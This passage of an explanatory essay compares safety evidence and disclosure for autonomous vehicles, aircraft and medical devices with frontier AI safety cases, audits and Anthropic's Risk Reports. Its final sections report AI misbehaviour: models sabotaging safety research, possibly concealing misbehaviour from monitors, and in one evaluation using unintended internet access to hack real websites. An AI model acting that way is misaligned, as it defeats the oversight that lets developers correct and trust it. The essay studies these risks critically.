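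The mileage requirement for cars can expose an obviously unsafe system, but meeting it is only weak evidence that a system is safe. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its true injury-crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles at 95% confidence, about 16 times the human benchmark Waymo uses. The case for deployment must therefore rest mainly on other evidence.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the permit application must include a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which may be less than the whole document. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews the case, but their usefulness will depend on whether they can see the underlying evidence.

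Developers must also report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The mileage lets the DMV calculate how often these events happen per mile. If something goes wrong, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, its vehicles' speed, or the locations or weather in which they operate, without shutting the company down.

### Aircraft, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must show the regulator how it met each requirement, including how the equipment behaves after failures and with bad sensor data. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are adapting this approach to machine learning instead of replacing it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, manufacturers will probably start with narrow uses that they can verify thoroughly. Since the industry's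 joint standard is still a draft, each manufacturer has to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence its system needs.

Medical device manufacturers usually have to send the FDA a submission before selling a device that poses more than a low risk. For many devices, the FDA mainly assesses whether the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model, the data used to train and test it, its performance and their plans for monitoring it. Manufacturers can also include a change control plan in the submission.

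Hospitals and patients see much less of the evidence than regulators do. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and more than 80% left out their ages. The FDA may have received this information, but a children's hospital could not tell from a summary without ages whether anyone had tested the device on children.

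The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including documentation and risk management. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the act's high-risk requirements mostly do not apply to them directly, so a developer of an automated car can't treat the act as its main route to approval.

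### Cruise: a video without an explanation

Regulators depend on companies to point out what matters. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She was severely injured.

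Nouri and colleagues report that the investigation attributed the crash to neither a hardware nor a software failure. The car had detected both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but after the collision it misclassified the crash as a side impact. It then pulled over, which is often sensible after a minor collision but here made the injuries worse.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event and relied on it to reveal the dragging, which they did not mention themselves. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA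 also left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not conclude that the company's leaders set out to deceive regulators. Even on this account, Cruise failed to disclose the most important fact about the crash, which was that the car had moved again with a person underneath it. Regulators needed to know this because the same thing could happen after another collision.

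The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions, and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed, so the crash was not the only reason.

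Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, withholding safety information can be a crime. Penalties give companies a reason to be open, but someone still has to notice when a report is incomplete. A standard form could help by including direct questions about whether the vehicle moved after the impact and where each injured person was.

### Buyers and operators

A buyer has to decide whether a product will be safe in the buyer's own operation, where conditions may differ from those the supplier tested. A buyer of the warehouse robot, for example, needs to know how many encounters with people the supplier assumed, because dangerous misses would be more frequent at a busier site.

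techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from a British technology trade association, notes that most operators of essential services buy AI instead of building it. It therefore recommends using the purchase as a checkpoint. Before signing, a water company can demand test results and a commitment to report failures, but afterwards it has much less influence. techUK also wants suppliers to be able to reuse evidence with several customers. This saves money, but each customer must still check that its site matches the tested conditions.

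Buyers often rely on certificates as well. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three schemes for AI products:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Documentation, quality management and, where relevant, data and model capabilities | EU approval, because BSI is not yet an authorised body under the AI Act |
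| Language model applications | Correctness, consistency, relevance and toxicity of answers | Safety of physical equipment connected to the application |
| Product risk management | How well the supplier identifies and controls risks | Compliance with the law |

The third scheme is the most relevant to safety-critical products. BSI bases it on a US risk management framework and an international standard. Successful suppliers receive a certificate, a technical report and a mark they can display. The mark shows that the supplier manages risk in an organised way, but not how often a robot will fail to detect a person, so buyers should also ask for the report.

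BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation. This is evidence of demand for certificates, which BSI sells, but not evidence that certified products are safer. Biometric Update suggests asking what the assessor examined, which requirements were applied, who did the work and who will recognise the result. For a learned component, a buyer should also ask which software version and operating domain the certificate covers.

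### Company management

Managers can see almost any evidence they ask for but rarely have time to read it, so they depend on staff to tell them which doubts remain. If every team reports only whether it passed, managers may know as little about open hazards as the ministry did about the Nimrod's.

BSI's research found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and only 28% knew what data their AI models used. These figures cover businesses in general, and carmakers probably do better. But managers who don't know where the data came from can't ask whether it included children or road workers. techUK recommends making clear who is responsible for the risk from an AI system from start to finish, which would also give engineers someone to tell when they find a problem that falls between two teams.

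A useful release summary puts failed tests and missing data before averages. It also gives managers options besides approving or rejecting the release, such as keeping the cars out of heavy rain until engineers fix a fault.

### What companies tell the public

NHTSA encourages developers of automated vehicles to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. Its 2017 guidance suggests 12 topics, including the operating domain, testing, cybersecurity and behaviour after a crash. According to *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, a US government filing, the aims include building public trust and letting companies present their approach to safety without revealing proprietary information.

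In February 2025, NHTSA's website linked to 28 companies' self-assessments or safety pages. A later version of the index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, names 26, including Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024, and Ike, which Nuro bought in 2020. Tesla is not listed. NHTSA states that a listing is not an endorsement.

Nouri and colleagues analysed the reports' accounts of continuous development. Ike gave its systems engineers responsibility for the safety of their own decisions and wanted near misses to lead to updated safety analyses. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, explained how it expands its operating domain in steps, but not how each step changes the safety requirements. An outsider would need to know this to judge whether the steps are safe.

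Readers can learn from these self-assessments where a vehicle is meant to operate and what the company considers important. The reports are much less useful for comparing companies, since NHTSA doesn't require them to include failure rates, pass marks or a list of unsolved problems. General Motors was one of the first to publish one, but that did not prevent Cruise's failure to disclose that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

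In 2019, after investigating a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit self-assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate those submissions. Self-assessments are still voluntary. Requiring them without evaluating them might only produce more promotional documents, so evaluation is at least as important as the requirement to submit.

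Company data pages can provide stronger evidence. For example, outsiders can repeat Waymo's comparison with human drivers, though they can't do so for the current software version alone.

Accurate numbers on a data page can also mislead. For years, Tesla's safety reports compared miles per crash for cars using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, with the US average. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the average includes city streets and much older cars. A fair comparison would use cars of similar age on the same type of road.

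The UN rules also require clear guidance for users on how an automated driving system works and what its limits are, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. If a car can hand back control, knowing when this will happen matters more to the driver than knowing the fleet's average crash rate.

### One result for three readers

Suppose a company tests a driverless shuttle on a track by moving a dummy out from behind a parked van. In dry daylight, at up to 25 km/h, the shuttle stops in time in all 3,000 tests. In rain, it hits the dummy in 2 of 300. The company has not tested it with wheelchair users. It could report this as follows:

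- To an engineer: "Version 4.2 had 0 failures in 3,000 dry daylight runs at up to 25 km/h. The 95% upper limit is 1 in 1,000, if the runs are independent and representative. In rain it had 2 failures in 300 runs (0.7%, upper limit 2.1%). No runs included wheelchair users. Repeat all tests after retraining."
- To a regulator: "The company requests a permit for dry daylight at up to 25 km/h. Version 4.2 stopped in all 3,000 track tests in those conditions, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 such encounters at 95% confidence. The company does not request permission for rain, where the shuttle hit the dummy in 2 of 300 tests. An attendant with a stop button will ride on board until tests with wheelchair users are complete."
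- To a passenger: "This shuttle runs only in dry daylight, at up to 25 km/h. In 3,000 track tests in those conditions, it always stopped for a dummy that moved into its path. It could still fail: the tests can't rule out about one failure in every 1,000 such situations. It hit the dummy in 2 of 300 tests in rain, so the service stops when it rains. A member of staff is on board because testing with wheelchair users is not finished."

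The explanation for passengers omits the version number and the statistical terms, but keeps the uncertainty and the limits that affect the ride. A headline such as "99.9% safe" would be wrong, because the 1 in 1,000 figure is an upper limit on failures when someone moves into the shuttle's path, not the chance of a crash on each trip. "Passed all 3,000 tests" would be accurate for dry daylight, but would leave out the two failures in rain.

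Medical research offers some support for reporting results as counts, such as "2 of 300 tests", although judging a shuttle's safety is a different task from diagnosis. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 doctors what a positive medical test meant. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when they received probabilities, and in 46% when they received counts of people.

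Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Readers might react differently to a number about their own risk of injury. A company could find out by giving the passenger notice to a few hundred people and asking them whether the shuttle runs in rain and whether it could fail to stop.

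## Do these practices carry over to general-purpose AI models?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, can do thousands of tasks that its developers never planned individually. The most capable are called frontier models. They might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, which could kill far more people than a plane crash. Yet outsiders check these models less rigorously than they check consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

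Safety specialists urge AI companies to borrow from older industries. In *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (The Straits Times, September 2026), Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation recommends two aviation practices: testing high-risk systems before use, and investigating accidents to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame. Both would suit AI companies, but the rest of the safety life cycle is harder to copy.

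### Flight software without an aircraft

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the conventional safety life cycle into eight steps. The first five run from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. The last three are specifying the system, verifying it and assembling the safety case.

The first five steps depend on knowing where people will use the system. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, because one customer may use it to write advertisements and another to check drug doses. The next two steps are difficult for any learned component, so frontier developers have trouble with all seven steps that feed into the safety case.

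Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures of modern aircraft have come from the early steps and never from verification. They also point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. A general-purpose model is like flight software sold before anyone has chosen an aircraft for it.

Developers also discover what a general-purpose model can do only after they have trained it. The SMIRK team trained its network specifically to detect pedestrians, whereas a frontier developer trains a network largely to predict text and then tests it for abilities, including dangerous ones. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that new prompts, further training or access to tools can change these abilities. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the model changes.

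Misuse is a further difficulty. A pedestrian detector is dangerous when it makes mistakes, but a general-purpose model can also be dangerous when it does exactly what a malicious user asks. Failure rates from ordinary use are weak evidence about this risk, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. Nuclear engineers define the worst attacks and accidents a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing the same for AI, but accept that listing enough attacks and accidents may be hard.

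### Safety cases for frontier models

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) proposed that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as a release.

Under one illustrative threshold, a model is unacceptably risky if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could show from operating experience that a model's risk is below this threshold, because the three-divided-by-the-rate rule would require 30 million years without such an event.

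The sketch relies instead on the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries. Testers look for specific dangerous abilities, and the developer leaves a safety margin to allow for a year of improvements in prompts and tools. When improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models.

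They also distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for managing risk. To make a safety case, the developer must show that the model complies with the framework and explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable.

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO offer reusable templates for such arguments. The examples below apply their categories to a chatbot that answers biology questions.

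| Part | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion, constraint, capability | The chatbot gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon (capability) |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative | Novices who use it do no better than those with a search engine (comparative) |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert, formal, operational, model-based | A trial in which two groups of novices plan a harmless but similar task (empirical) |

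The comparison in the table, like other claims to be no worse than an alternative, would not show that the alternative is safe. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, so it provides little evidence of how the templates would work for catastrophic risks.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine leading AI companies and their models, including those that only employees use. Auditors would see confidential material such as training records and decisions about safety, and would interview staff. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, because a software update can make an audit misleading within days.

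The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best that auditors do today, and the recommended starting point for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

These levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit, whereas safety integrity levels describe how dependable a system must be. A level 4 audit could provide high confidence that a model is dangerous.

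Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the proposal. They also recognise that auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them, and want another body to supervise the auditors.

### Three ways to go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or communicate its claims badly. They wrote this before Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started publishing regular Risk Reports. Those reports are now a good test of the critique, although they don't cover the practices of Anthropic's competitors.

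Anthropic publishes three main kinds of document. Its safety framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each new model comes with a system card that describes the tests run on it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the company's models together and must explain whether their benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's policy now calls for "a strong argument" that risks are contained. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level of capability, but Anthropic considers such lists too rigid for future models. The UK Ministry of Defence made a similar change in 2005.

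### Which risks the reports cover

The August 2026 Risk Report covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that acts in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable, such as sabotaging safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the list leaves out cyberattacks.

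Bloomfield and Rushby object more broadly to focusing on catastrophes. They argue that minor harms can become intolerable when millions of people use a product, and that mediocre AI could cause unemployment or mistrust of institutions even without malicious users. Anthropic says it addresses other risks through its usage policy and its research on society. That division of work is reasonable, but it means that a "low" rating in a Risk Report does not measure a model's overall safety.

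For misalignment, the report lists eight routes to catastrophe and claims that this list is sufficient. Holloway's small safety case relies on a similar assumption, that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. The critic thezvi disputes the report's claim, arguing that a company that has prepared for eight known dangers has given little evidence that it is prepared for a ninth.

Contractors talk to Anthropic's models to help train them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic's February 2026 report had overlooked the contractors' platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

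Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this mistake of drawing the system boundary around the model and leaving out the people and services that surround it. Anthropic later had a model screen every message the contractors sent. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate tests, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring if the screening model rarely misses harmful conversations. Anthropic still concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

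### How good the evidence is

Companies test models with sample questions and with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give "very low confidence", because no accepted theory connects the test results to how the model will behave in use.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities is also weakening. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The Next Web reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

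METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR agreed with the original report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. The report therefore failed as a safety case, even though its conclusion was probably right. METR's review shows why outsiders should check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

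Much of the August argument about misalignment depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If this is false, the lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence, and several other claims fail too. Listing those claims separately makes the argument seem to have more independent support than it does. The warehouse robot's two sensors had the same weakness, because dust could block both.

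The critic also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one evaluation, AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company found only in a later review. Anthropic had admitted in an April 2026 risk update to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made its model Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but said the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

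### What readers can learn

Anthropic's reports contain more bad news than purely promotional documents would. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and thezvi, who was sceptical at first, now considers the reports valuable.

They are still hard to use. The August report is 186 pages long, and it gives ratings such as "low" and "very low" instead of failure rates that a reader could check against experience. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Allowing for uncertainty is sensible, but it means the rating does not follow from the argument alone.

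Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a short summary of why a system is safe and under what conditions. They also want counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. METR's review partly served as a counter-case.

### Who can say no?

An aircraft manufacturer cannot approve its own airliner for passengers. Anthropic's policy works differently:

| Question | New airliner | Anthropic's models |
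|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the safety argument? | The regulator | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The regulator, with numerical limits for equipment failures | The company, which weighs risks against benefits |
| Is outside review compulsory? | Yes | Only in certain cases |
| What happens if the argument fails? | The regulator can ground the aircraft | The company decides, with a duty to delay in two situations |

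The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and when redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that works alongside the board, can also request one. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but have no veto. They get 30 days to comment and may finish after the company has made its decision.

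METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published for Anthropic, and in March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The trust did not request a review of the August report, but Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the draft. The review's criticisms were that one section was too reassuring and that the company had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The comments were useful, but a company's own product is not an independent assessor, especially of a report on whether such products can be trusted.

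Anthropic kept developing new models when the misalignment rating rose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public ones. The higher rating may not be the reason, since thezvi suggests several other possible reasons, including that the model was built for internal work.

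Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now promises to delay only for models above the research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong protections is close behind, although Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

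Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite adds that the company could always revise its commitments, but acknowledges that Anthropic had given people the impression of a binding promise to pause.

Critics worry that a company under pressure will loosen its safety limits rather than change its plans. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that "significantly help" attackers to models that can replace scarce experts. The August report said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger more closely. It may be right, but if a carmaker relaxed a braking requirement that its next car would have failed, it would have to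 justify the change to someone outside the company. The critic thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons when a decision is pending.

A regulator can hold competing aircraft manufacturers to the same standard, so they don't face Anthropic's dilemma in the same form. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. Those bodies would first need to settle how much risk is acceptable. Britain did this for nuclear power partly through a public inquiry. But Alan Tan, an aviation law professor at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times there is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety in AI.
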